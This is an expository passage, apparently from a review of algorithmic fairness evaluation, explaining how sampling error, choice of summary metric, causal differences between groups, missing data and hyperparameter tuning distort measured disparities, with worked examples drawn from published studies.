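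### Summaries over many groups

Combining attributes produces many small groups. Five racial categories, two sexes and eight age bands make 80 groups. The usual summary of disparity is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, but chance alone can make this difference large when the groups are small.

Suppose a model has a true positive rate of exactly 0.8 in ten groups, and the test set contains 50 positive cases from each. The standard error of each measured rate is

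√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

With ten groups, the highest and lowest measured rates are typically about three standard errors apart, so the expected gap is 0.17 even though the model treats every group equally well. The expected gap grows as the groups get smaller. Dividing 5,000 positive cases into ten groups gives an expected gap of about 0.06, while dividing them into 100 groups gives about 0.28.

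*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that six common summaries all have this flaw, some by proof and others by simulation. Because the inflation depends on the number and size of the groups, it also distorts comparisons. A model may seem less fair across languages than across age bands just because the data contain more languages. A developer might then reduce the model's accuracy to correct a difference that doesn't exist.

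The variance of the groups' rates has a simple correction:

corrected variance = observed variance − average over groups of [rate × (1 − rate) / n]

Here n is the number of people used to calculate each rate, and the average estimates the variance that chance alone would produce. In the example with ten groups, the observed variance averages about 0.0032, and the correction subtracts about the same amount, leaving roughly zero. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues report zero. Researchers who estimate uncertainty by resampling their data need a second correction, because each resample adds more random variation.

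Lum and colleagues applied their method to a model trained on the Adult dataset. Before the corrections, the model's true positive rate appeared to vary considerably by race and by age. After applying them, the researchers could no longer rule out that the rate was the same in every group. This doesn't show that the model was fair. The smallest racial category made up 0.9% of the test data and the oldest age band 0.1%, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

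The corrected variance can also hide a poor result for one group. If nine groups have a true positive rate of 0.8 and the tenth has 0.5, the standard deviation is less than 0.1, even though the tenth group's rate is 0.3 below the others. Researchers still need each group's rate and the number of people behind it.

### How the choice of summary decides the winner

Even without sampling error, different summaries can favour different models. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, examine this for language models that sort text into several classes, such as biographies by profession. Researchers first have to summarise the differences between groups within each class, then combine the classes. Many common choices are versions of the generalized mean:

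M = [(v₁^p + v₂^p + … + vₙ^p) / n]^(1/p)

The v's are the values to combine, such as the gap in each profession. A higher p gives more weight to the largest values. Suppose one model has gaps of 0.02 in three professions and 0.30 in a fourth, while another has a gap of 0.10 in all four.

| Summary | First model | Second model | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (p = 1) | 0.09 | 0.10 | first |
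| Quadratic mean (p = 2) | 0.15 | 0.10 | second |
| Maximum (p = infinity) | 0.30 | 0.10 | second |

Small gaps in other professions can offset a large gap in one if researchers report the mean, but not if they report the maximum. Researchers also have to choose between differences and ratios. Approval rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, but applicants in one group are twice as likely to be approved. Han and colleagues ask researchers to state which formula they used and why, but don't prescribe one for every case.

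Results also depend on the underlying fairness metric. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared 17 methods (12 algorithms, some counted several times with different settings) on eight tasks, using four fairness metrics and 11 measures of performance. Fairness improved significantly in 46% of scenarios, but the share ranged from 24% to 59% depending on the fairness metric. A researcher who chose the metric after seeing the results could therefore make the same methods look much more or less successful. Performance fell significantly in 53% of scenarios, and both fairness and performance got worse in 25%. The best method beat the others in only 30% of scenarios.

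The metrics tend to move together. When Chen and colleagues later tested eight methods, changes in the SPD, the equal opportunity difference and the average odds difference were positively correlated. But agreement between metrics doesn't show that any of them measures the harm that matters in a given case. Mittelstadt and colleagues use face recognition to show how this harm depends on the application. When police use it to search a crowd for wanted people, a false positive can lead to a wrongful arrest. When a government uses it to check that migrants are meeting their visa conditions, a false negative can make someone appear to have broken the rules. Even if the software is identical, a fairness test needs to compare false positive rates between groups for the first use and false negative rates for the second.

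### What to report instead of one number

The most useful replacement for a single gap is a table of four counts for each group: true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. The lending example needs only eight counts per model. Researchers should report these counts for both the ordinary model and the mitigated one. Readers can then calculate approval rates, error rates and accuracy, see which groups gained or lost, and judge how much data each figure is based on.

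Some things don't show up in these counts:

- **Ranking within groups.** The AUC for each group shows whether a method has damaged the model's ability to tell people apart. If an organisation has a fixed capacity, researchers should also compare the models at that selection rate.
- **Changed decisions.** A model may approve 40 people in a group both before and after mitigation, but not the same 40. Researchers can report how many decisions changed in each direction, separately for people with positive and negative outcomes.
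- **Combined groups.** These need their own counts, because totals by race and by sex don't determine the numbers for each combination.
- **Ordinary variation.** Tomar recommends rerunning the evaluation with a different seed and reporting how often the worst-off group changes. In the census tests, the worst-off combination differed between two ordinary models in 58% of the comparable cases, so naming it after a single run can be misleading.

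A summary number is still useful for comparing hundreds of models, as long as researchers state its formula and, where possible, correct it for the number and size of the groups. Most of the other figures require no new data, because researchers have already calculated them or can calculate them from the same predictions. The main obstacle to publishing them is that exact counts for very small groups might reveal something about an individual. An organisation can merge those groups in the public version and give the full table to an auditor.

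## Deciding whether a gap between groups shows unfairness

Results broken down by group show which groups a model serves badly, but not why. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable test of fairness. Even the best possible model can perform unequally when the data are accurate and represent the population well.

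### A gap without a worse model

Suppose a hospital uses a model that predicts heart disease from blood pressure alone, and a given blood pressure carries the same risk in both groups. The model predicts heart disease whenever the risk is above 50%.

| Blood pressure | Chance of illness | Prediction | People in Group A | People in Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | healthy | 600 | 200 |
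| Raised | 60% | ill | 200 | 600 |
| High | 90% | ill | 200 | 200 |

No model could make fewer mistakes in either group with this information. Its results still differ widely.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 72% |
| True positive rate | 83% | 96% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 59% |
| Share of positive predictions that are right | 75% | 68% |

The equalized odds difference is 0.43 because more of Group B has raised blood pressure, where the outcome is hardest to predict. A difference this large looks like serious bias against healthy members of Group B, but if both groups have the same cut-off, only a model that flags everyone or no one would bring it to zero.

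Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the decision threshold, whereas fairness in law and economics usually concerns whether borderline cases face the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) explain this problem, which economists call infra-marginality, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*. In the COMPAS data, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If those figures reflect real differences in risk, even a tool that estimated every individual's risk correctly would normally have unequal error rates. A later version of the paper argues that the best decisions almost always conflict with equal error rates.

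This shows that a gap can arise without unfairness, but it doesn't show that the gaps in COMPAS arose that way. Those gaps remained in the sensitivity analysis by Fogliato and colleagues even when both groups reoffended equally often.

### What differs between the groups

The metrics we should expect to be equal across groups depend on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues describe the possibilities with causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The features may influence the outcome, as blood pressure influences heart disease, or the outcome may produce the features, as a tumour produces a shadow on a scan.

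The table shows what holds for the best possible model in each case. "No" means the figures are not guaranteed to be equal, although they could match by coincidence.

| Setting | What differs between groups | Equal true and false positive rates? | Do equal scores mean equal risk? | Adjusting for this removes the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | how common each feature is | no | yes | features or score |
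| Outcome shift | the risk for people with the same features | no | only if the model uses group membership | score, if the model uses group membership |
| Label shift | how common the outcome is | only if the model does not use group membership | only if the model uses group membership | outcome if the model ignores group membership, score if it uses it |
| Presentation shift | the features of people with the same outcome | no | only if the model uses group membership | score, if the model uses group membership |
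| Combined shifts | two of these at once | no | only if the model uses group membership | score, if the model uses group membership |

None of the settings guarantees equal accuracy or an SPD of zero. The blood pressure example is a covariate shift.

Under label shift, making a model better for both groups can create a gap in error rates. Pfohl and colleagues simulated a condition that affects 50% of one group and 10% of the other. Affected people have a higher measurement on average, by the same amount in both groups. From their settings, we can calculate how the two best models would perform at a 50% threshold.

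| | Model without group membership | Model with group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the condition is common | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy where it is rare | 90% | 93% |
| True positive rate where it is common | 72% | 84% |
| True positive rate where it is rare | 72% | 46% |

The second model needs stronger evidence before it diagnoses a rare condition, so it misses more cases in that group but raises far fewer false alarms. A hospital might reasonably object to missing 54% of cases, which would be a reason to lower the threshold, since accuracy weights missed cases and false alarms equally.

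Different base rates can also hide a disadvantage. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined predictions of death in US intensive care units. They attribute the difference in accuracy between African American and white patients entirely to different death rates. At equal death rates, the predictions were consistently less accurate for African American patients. The AUC was nevertheless higher for African American patients because the scores ranked them better, but their predicted risks were badly miscalibrated. Flores and colleagues treat this result as an illustration because African American patients made up only about a tenth of the data, and about a tenth of all patients died.

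### Comparing people with the same features

To find out whether different features explain a gap, an evaluator can compare groups after giving them the same mix of features. Pfohl and colleagues do this with weights. For Group B in the blood pressure example, the calculation is:

1. Estimate the share of people at each blood pressure who belong to Group B. It is 25% for normal, 75% for raised and 50% for high. With many features, this step requires a second model that predicts group membership.
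2. Use these shares to weight all 2,000 people. The weighted population then has the same mix of blood pressures as Group B.
3. Calculate the model's accuracy in the weighted population: 0.2 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 72%.
4. Subtract this from the accuracy in Group B, which is also 72%.

The difference is zero, so blood pressure explains why accuracy in Group B is below the overall average.

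The weighted population still includes Group B, which makes any remaining difference look smaller than the gap between the two groups. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, developed an alternative to explain why models get worse in new settings. It weights both sides to a shared distribution:

shared share ∝ (share in A × share in B) / (share in A + share in B)

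In the example, this gives both groups 37.5% normal, 37.5% raised and 25% high blood pressure.

Now suppose instead that members of Group B are more exposed to air pollution, which the hospital does not record, so 30% rather than 10% of those with normal blood pressure are ill. The model's predictions stay the same.

| | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
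| Same risks, unweighted | 84% | 72% | 83% | 96% |
| Same risks, weighted | 79% | 79% | 92% | 92% |
| Pollution affects B, unweighted | 84% | 68% | 83% | 90% |
| Pollution affects B, weighted | 79% | 71% | 92% | 80% |

In the pollution example, the model looks better for ill members of Group B on unweighted true positive rates, but weighting reverses this. Group B's rate was high only because most of its ill members had raised or high blood pressure, which the model always flags.

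A conditional independence test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. The hypothesis is that among people with the same blood pressure, the joint distribution of prediction and outcome does not depend on group membership. Pfohl and colleagues test this by resampling the test data 10,000 times and checking whether the confidence interval for the weighted difference includes zero. In the pollution example, 60 of 600 people with normal blood pressure are ill in Group A and 60 of 200 in Group B, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. With a tenth as many people, the same difference would be less than twice its standard error, so a test could easily miss it.

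Evaluators can also adjust for the model's score instead of the features, to check whether people with the same score have the same risk in each group. COMPAS fails this test when the groups are women and men. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than half of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. A woman with a seven was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a five.

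But passing the score test is weak evidence of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that bases its scores only on an applicant's neighbourhood and ignores income and credit history. If both groups default equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores pass the test, yet the bank can use them to refuse reliable minority borrowers who live in high-risk areas.

### What the experiments found

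Pfohl and colleagues tested their predictions on simulated data, with 50,000 people for training and 20,000 for testing in each setting, and the results generally matched. Adding group membership improved the model's predictions in every setting except covariate shift and one in which the features already revealed the group. Adjusting for features removed the differences in performance between groups in those two settings.

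They then used California census data for 2013 to 2018. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other was to predict whether a person on a low income had public health insurance.

| Group | People in income task | High income | Public insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 412,572 | 50% | 30% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20% | 39% |
| Asian | 151,163 | 45% | 29% |
| Black | 40,764 | 33% | 51% |
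| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37% | 32% |
| Other | 8,910 | 30% | 40% |

These base rates alone make plain accuracy hard to compare between groups. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would be correct for 80% of Hispanic people and only half of white people.

The recorded features explained more of the differences in performance between groups in the income task than in the insurance task. Adding race and ethnicity improved income predictions only slightly, but it improved insurance predictions for nearly every group. In the insurance task, the features generally did not explain the differences, so the data probably lack something that matters for coverage and varies between groups. In the income task, scores for the "Other" group remained unreliable even when the model was given each person's group, but a separate model for that group corrected them. Pfohl and colleagues suggest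 that the shared model had fitted this small group poorly.

### When adjustment gives false reassurance

The weighted comparison can't distinguish an unavoidable gap from one that a better model would reduce. Suppose the hospital's model flags only people with high blood pressure. Its accuracy falls to 80% in Group A and 60% in Group B, but the gap disappears after weighting because the model makes the same mistakes at each blood pressure in both groups. The best model would be four points more accurate for Group A and 12 points for Group B, which would shrink the gap from 20 points to 12. Because of this limit, which Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge, an evaluator also needs evidence that the model fits the data well.

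Even the best model is limited by the features it has. Another medical test for people with raised blood pressure would help Group B most, so a hospital that decided not to offer one would be partly responsible for the gap.

The method also fails when the features reveal the group, as chest X-rays reveal sex. The weights for women are then close to one for women and close to zero for men, so the evaluator compares women with themselves and finds no difference. The evaluator would find no difference even if doctors had missed half of the women's cases and the labels contained the same errors.

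### When people are missing from the data

Everything so far assumes that the data represent the population. In the first version of the blood pressure example, both groups have the same risks. If the hospital's records omit half of the ill members of Group B, 43% of that group's recorded members with raised blood pressure will appear to be ill, instead of 60%. A test that adjusts for blood pressure will then find a difference in risk between the groups that doesn't exist.

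A model trained on these records with group membership as an input will predict that people in Group B with raised blood pressure are healthy. Its scores are perfectly calibrated on the records, so it passes the score test. In the real population, it detects 32% of the ill people in Group B and 83% in Group A. Comparing true positive rates on the records would reveal this gap, because omitting ill people at random does not change the rate. But an evaluator who trusted the score test might dismiss the gap as a natural result of the groups' different risks.

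Simply comparing the groups fails in other cases. Accuracy in Group B appears to be 71% on these records when it is actually 60%. In the earlier lending example, a bank that knew only the outcomes of approved applicants would have seen no equal opportunity difference.

Pfohl and colleagues work out when the best model that uses group membership can survive such selection:

- If inclusion depends only on features or group membership, its scores stay correct for every group.
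- If inclusion depends only on the outcome, equal scores still mean equal risk, but the scores are wrong for everyone.
- If inclusion depends on the outcome together with features or group membership, neither property is guaranteed.

Their simulation of the last case kept 80% of negative cases in both groups, but 50% of positive cases in one group and 25% in the other. A true risk of 50% would then appear as 38% in the first group and 24% in the second.

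If a hospital knew that half of Group B's ill members were missing from its records, it could count each remaining one twice and recover the correct results, but it can't learn this from the records alone. When the hospital knows only part of the selection process, it may still be able to put a limit on how wrong its results could be. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) proposes a way to estimate a model's worst-case performance on the people missing from the data, and tests it on synthetic data and two collections of medical records.

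Someone also has to decide which population matters. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) asks whether to judge a hiring system on a company's own applicants or on everyone who applies for similar jobs. A company with a history of discrimination may have discouraged some people from applying, so its system could look fair if judged only on those who still do.

### Explaining away real harm

Even when the data are complete, finding a factor that explains a gap does not show that the gap is fair. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) imagine a face recognition system that performs poorly on hairstyles that are more common among one gender. Adjusting for hairstyle could make the gender gap disappear, but people of that gender would still experience more errors. Barocas and colleagues consider it reasonable to call this a gender disparity, but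 accept that information about hairstyles would help developers find its cause.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) studies the same problem in human decisions. For example, the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) involved an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with job performance. A statistician who compared only employees with the same education could have found little racial disparity, because the analysis would have treated the unjustified requirement as legitimate.

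Jung and colleagues measured the effect in 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City from 2008 to 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people.

| Adjustment | Odds that police frisk a Black or Hispanic person, relative to a white person |
|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 |
| All information recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 |
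| Estimated chance of carrying a weapon | about 2 |

The second comparison adjusts for details such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded at different rates for different races but which predicted weapons poorly. The third adjusts for details only to the extent that they help predict weapons. It gives a larger disparity than the raw figures because the white people police stopped were more likely to be armed (2.7%, compared with 1.5% of Black people and 1.7% of Hispanic people).

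This approach works only if the decision has a clear and legitimate purpose. Police might argue that frisks also deter crime in some areas, but when Jung and colleagues adjusted for location, the odds ratios were still 2.0 for Black people and 1.6 for Hispanic people. The approach also relies on risk estimates learned only from people police had frisked, but the disparity remained when the researchers allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled the odds of both a frisk and finding a weapon.

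Developers can take the equivalent precaution with a model by asking why each control variable differs between groups before adjusting for it. If one group's hospitals have older scanners, developers can learn what to fix by adjusting for image quality, but patients in that group still receive worse diagnoses until someone fixes it.

### The case for plain reporting

Simply comparing results between groups can expose a problem without a causal theory. Barocas and colleagues point to Gender Shades, a 2018 study of three commercial programs that infer gender from photographs. The programs made more errors for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall. Follow-up work found that the companies had addressed the disparities. An analysis that adjusted for other factors might have taken longer and given the companies more assumptions to dispute.

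Barocas and colleagues nevertheless consider most well-known evaluations of this kind exploratory, meaning they can uncover possible disparities but not give conclusive evidence about them. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that face recognition systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person when that person was Asian. The institute noted that the time between the two photographs also differed between groups, which may explain the result.

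They describe three ways to handle such factors:

- **Use data that reflect real conditions.** This shows what people are likely to experience, but other factors can still confuse the comparison.
- **Hold a factor constant.** Testing faces only in good light makes groups easier to compare, but hides the fact that poor light causes more trouble for people with darker skin.
- **Test a range of values in every group.** This gives the most conclusive evidence, but requires enough people in each combination.

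The last option often requires new data. Gender Shades found that darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one existing face dataset and 4.4% of another, so it introduced a new dataset of photographs of members of six national parliaments.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend using their methods alongside plain results, so the two positions are compatible. Plain results from a representative sample show how often the model fails each group, and the adjusted results help explain why. Both rely on the recorded outcomes, and Barocas and colleagues warn that the results will be "meaningless" if those outcomes are wrong and nobody can identify how. That is slightly too strong, since a sensitivity analysis can still rule out some explanations.

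## Telling a real improvement from noise and tuning

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 40 ill patients from a small group and 400 from a large one. The model's true positive rate is really 0.8 in both groups, but chance will make the measured rates differ. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 40 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.066

so 95% of such tests will give a gap within about 0.13 of the true one. If a mitigation method then appears to reduce the gap from 0.08 to 0.03, the whole improvement may consist of two patients, because detecting two more of the 40 raises the small group's rate by 0.05. Adding patients from the large group hardly helps. With 4,000 of them instead of 400, the margin would still be 0.12.

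In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object to fixed thresholds, such as calling any SPD above 0.2 unfair, because these thresholds treat a group of ten like a group of 10,000. Instead, they test whether chance could explain the gap. If the test data include at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals both inside and outside the group, they use a standard error like the one above. Otherwise they use a Bayesian simulation, which suits small samples better. Some groups are too small for any test. If a model refuses 90% of people overall, then even a group whose members are all refused needs at least 35 members for the result to be significant evidence of a disadvantage.

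*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) applies the same kind of test to 20 random splits of COMPAS and Adult. For one small combined group in COMPAS, a fixed threshold would have flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while the test's result was the same in all of them. Some of that stability may come from a lack of data, since a test with too little data to detect anything would also produce the same result every time.

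The usual formula also fails for rates near 0 or 1. If a model detects all 40 patients, the formula gives a margin of zero. For such rates, the toolbox *meval* (2025) uses the Wilson interval, which in this example runs from 91% to 100%.

A result that is not statistically significant doesn't show that a model is fair, because a measured gap of 0.03 with a margin of error of 0.13 is compatible with a true gap of 0.16. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule with four outcomes: mitigate, collect more data, monitor or do nothing. The choice depends on the size of the gap, the probability that the gap exceeds a chosen threshold, the width of the interval and the number of positive cases. In the paper's simulations, the rule lowered the average loss from decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the gap alone. The reduction depends on the loss assigned to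 each kind of mistake, which will differ between a hospital and an advertiser.

### Comparing two models on the same people

Testing two models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because patients whom both models detect, or both miss, cancel out. Only changed decisions matter. For each group,

change in rate = (gained − lost) / n

variance of the change = [(gained + lost) / n − (change in rate)²] / n

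where n is the number of ill patients, "gained" counts those whom only the new model detects and "lost" counts those whom only the old one does.

| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 40 | 400 |
| Gained | 3 | 4 |
| Lost | 1 | 4 |
| Change in true positive rate | +0.05 | 0 |

Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.05, so the gap fell by 0.05 with a margin of error of 0.10. If the hospital had tested each model on different patients, the margin would have been 0.18. Both margins are larger than the drop, so neither comparison shows an improvement. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the margins would be 0.03 and 0.06, and only the paired comparison would show that the method had worked.

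With so few changed decisions, the formula is only approximate. Resampling works for any metric, though it can't make up for a tiny sample either:

1. Draw 40 patients at random from the small group and 400 from the large one, allowing repeats. Keep each patient's outcome and both predictions together.
2. Calculate the gap for each model and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

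The gaps should keep their signs. Absolute values can't fall below zero, so chance alone pushes their average up.

### Other splits and other models

These intervals describe two finished models. That is enough for a hospital choosing between them, but a researcher who claims a method works must also show that the result doesn't depend on which people happened to be in the training data.

In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) tested how much results vary between random splits of the data, using four mitigation methods, several ordinary classifiers and five datasets. They split each dataset ten times, into two thirds for training and one third for testing, and calculated the standard deviation of every measure. Fairness varied surprisingly widely between splits, and no method was both fairer and more accurate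 than the others on every dataset. On the Adult dataset, one method seemed to offer the best balance between accuracy and fairness by sex, but its fairness varied so much that they considered it a less desirable choice. Another dataset, on firefighter promotions, has only 118 people, so each test set contained about 39.

They recommended reporting results from a moderate number of random splits, and later work supports this. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) drew 1,000 records from a credit dataset 10,000 times, trained a model on each sample and found that measured fairness varied widely. But repeated splits reuse the same people. If a dataset has 40 ill patients in the small group, ten splits of it still contain only those 40. Dividing the standard deviation by √10, as if the splits were ten new datasets, therefore makes the result look too certain.

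Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, kept the test set fixed and varied the training data. They resampled the training set 101 times, trained a model on each version and compared the predictions for each person. They repeated this for ten splits. Their measure, self-consistency, is the chance that two of the models agree:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × (yes votes) × (no votes) / (101 × 100)

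If 90 models predict that a defendant will reoffend and 11 predict the opposite, self-consistency is 0.80. An almost even vote gives about 0.5. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants scored below 0.7. Nearly a quarter scored about 0.5, so their predictions depended almost entirely on which model was used. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) later found a similar problem among ordinary models of similar accuracy, with 93% of people in COMPAS getting different predictions from different models, compared with 17% in Adult.

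Cooper and colleagues then combined the models by majority vote and made no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75, meaning that fewer than 87 of the 101 models agreed. They concluded that most benchmark tasks are close to fair before any mitigation. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was 1.8 or 3.0 percentage points, depending on the version of the procedure. Adult was one of two exceptions, with a gap in false negative rates between women and men of 4.1 or 5.8 points.

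A method that closes a benchmark gap has not achieved much if the gap is mostly luck. The voting procedure deserves less credit than the headline result suggests. On COMPAS, the average gap was already 2.1 points without it, and on a set of New York mortgage applications it raised the gap from 0.7 points to 1.1 or 2.2. The figures with voting also leave out everyone on whom the models disagreed, and someone still has to decide those cases. On Adult, one version was wrong about roughly 40% of the people it left out.

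Variance can't explain every gap in COMPAS. Like Cooper and colleagues, Ceccon and colleagues averaged over repeated runs of logistic regression, but they still found a large gap between white and Black non-reoffenders. The two studies compared different groups, however, and may have prepared the data differently. Cooper and colleagues also trained new models, so their findings don't show that the commercial COMPAS tool is fair. And a court that uses one model exposes defendants to that model's gap, even if the average gap over 101 models is small.

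### How tuning creates a winner

Most methods have settings that the researcher must choose, such as how quickly a network learns or how strongly it penalises unfairness. Suppose ten settings all have a true gap of 0.08, and chance independently moves each measured gap by a standard deviation of 0.03. The smallest measured gap will average about 0.03. A researcher who reports it next to a single run of ordinary training will seem to have cut the gap by more than half, although no setting is fairer than any other.

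Using the same settings for every method doesn't solve the problem, because those settings may suit one method better than another. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark for methods that act during training, standardised the data preparation and used one group of settings. HSIC, a method named after the measure of dependence it penalises, had the best overall results. Ganesh and colleagues reran the benchmark's code with seven methods on seven tabular datasets. They tried seven combinations of network size, learning rate and batch size (the number of examples the network processes at a time), and varied the random seed and the strength of each method.

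On Adult, two other methods matched or beat HSIC under some settings. With a large batch and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well elsewhere failed to learn, while two that had not stood out before produced good fairness scores. HSIC was also not the clear winner on COMPAS or German Credit, two small datasets that had little effect on the benchmark's overall result. When Ganesh and colleagues compared only the best models from each method, several methods were competitive on almost every dataset, and all seven were competitive on German Credit.

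This is good evidence against a universal ranking of the methods, but weaker evidence that they are equally good. The comparison relies on reading plots, and choosing the best of many runs favors lucky ones. German Credit also has only 1,000 people, which may be too few to show a difference between the methods.

### Tuning on data that resemble the test set

A researcher can also choose settings using information that users of the method won't have. Suppose 90% of the training data come from Group A and 10% from Group B. One version of a model is 95% accurate for A and 60% for B, and another is 88% accurate for A and 80% for B. The first version scores higher on validation data (held-out data for choosing settings) with the same proportions, by 91.5% to 87.2%, but the second scores higher on balanced validation data, by 84% to 77.5%. If the test set is balanced too, tuning on balanced data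 will make the method look better than it would if the researcher had tuned on data with the original proportions, which is all that users will have.

*An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) examined seven methods on three benchmarks, using the same network for every method on a given benchmark. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up 0.86% of the training images. Biased MNIST contains digits with seven misleading clues, such as background colour, and GQA-OOD contains questions about photographs. The table shows accuracy for ordinary training and four of the methods, averaged with equal weight for each group.

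| | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Extra weight for small groups | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO (trains for the worst group) | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Learning from Failure (needs no group labels) | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling (needs no group labels) | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

All five methods that needed labels for the misleading clue did worse than ordinary training on both harder benchmarks. On GQA-OOD, this is partly because the average includes versions with up to 133,328 groups. With only two groups, Group DRO reached 46.9%. Shrestha and colleagues got these results with favourable tuning, since they chose the settings on validation data with the same equal weighting as the test.

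Shrestha and colleagues then trained nine versions of each method and chose between them using different weightings of the groups, from heavily favouring the rare ones to exaggerating the imbalance in the training data. On CelebA, three label-based methods had improved on ordinary training, but their accuracy for blond men depended strongly on the weighting. The two methods least affected by the weighting had not improved on ordinary training. The CelebA and GQA-OOD models were each run only once, so small differences, such as 88.6% against 88.5%, are not evidence of a real improvement.

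Just Train Twice had a similar weakness in the newer tests by Alloula and colleagues. Tuning on a less biased validation set is legitimate if users will have one too, but then the ordinarily trained model used for comparison must also be tuned on that set.

Even with the right validation data, which method performs best can depend on the rule for choosing a version of each. Han and colleagues compared four methods on biographies labelled by profession. INLP repeatedly removes group information from a text's features. The other three are variants of adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to detect the group. The table shows how far each chosen model was from perfect accuracy and fairness, so lower is better.

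| Rule for choosing the version | INLP | Adv | DAdv | A-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Highest fairness, losing at most 10 points of accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| Shortest distance from perfect | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |

Each method wins once. Han and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by measuring the area under a method's whole trade-off curve, which puts DAdv slightly ahead. But the full curve includes versions nobody would use, so they also let researchers restrict the area to acceptable levels of accuracy and fairness.

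### Putting methods on an equal footing

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) identify two further errors in comparisons with post-processing, which sets a separate threshold for each group after training. Researchers often require post-processing to remove the gap between groups completely while allowing their own method to leave some of it. The two methods may also start from different underlying models.

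| | Gap allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New method with boosted trees | 0.05 | 84% |
| Post-processed logistic regression | 0 | 80% |
| Post-processed logistic regression | 0.05 | 82% |
| Post-processed boosted trees | 0.05 | 84.5% |

The new method seems four points better than post-processing, but it is half a point worse when both use boosted trees and may leave the same gap.

To make fair comparisons possible, Cruz and Hardt use what they call unprocessing. They take the scores from a model trained with a fairness method and choose the group thresholds that maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. This reveals how good the underlying scores are. Their full procedure for each dataset was:

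1. Train 1,000 models, 50 for each of 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with randomly chosen settings.
2. Unprocess every model on validation data and select the most accurate.
3. Post-process that single model for every permitted equalized odds difference, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

In a comparison of 11,000 models across six datasets and 11 scenarios, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat every other method, within the 95% intervals. The main tests used US census data with 0.6 to 2.3 million records, so sampling error was small. Strict equality between groups may require randomising some decisions, and allowing a small gap can remove that need.

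In three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate model, which produced the winning scores, had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt would reply that the method helped by producing better scores, and that choosing thresholds is then enough to control fairness. Theory supports this when the scores are close to the best possible predictions, which is plausible for boosted trees on large tables. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) supports part of the explanation, because it estimates the best achievable trade-off between accuracy and fairness on several benchmarks and finds that leading methods are close to it.

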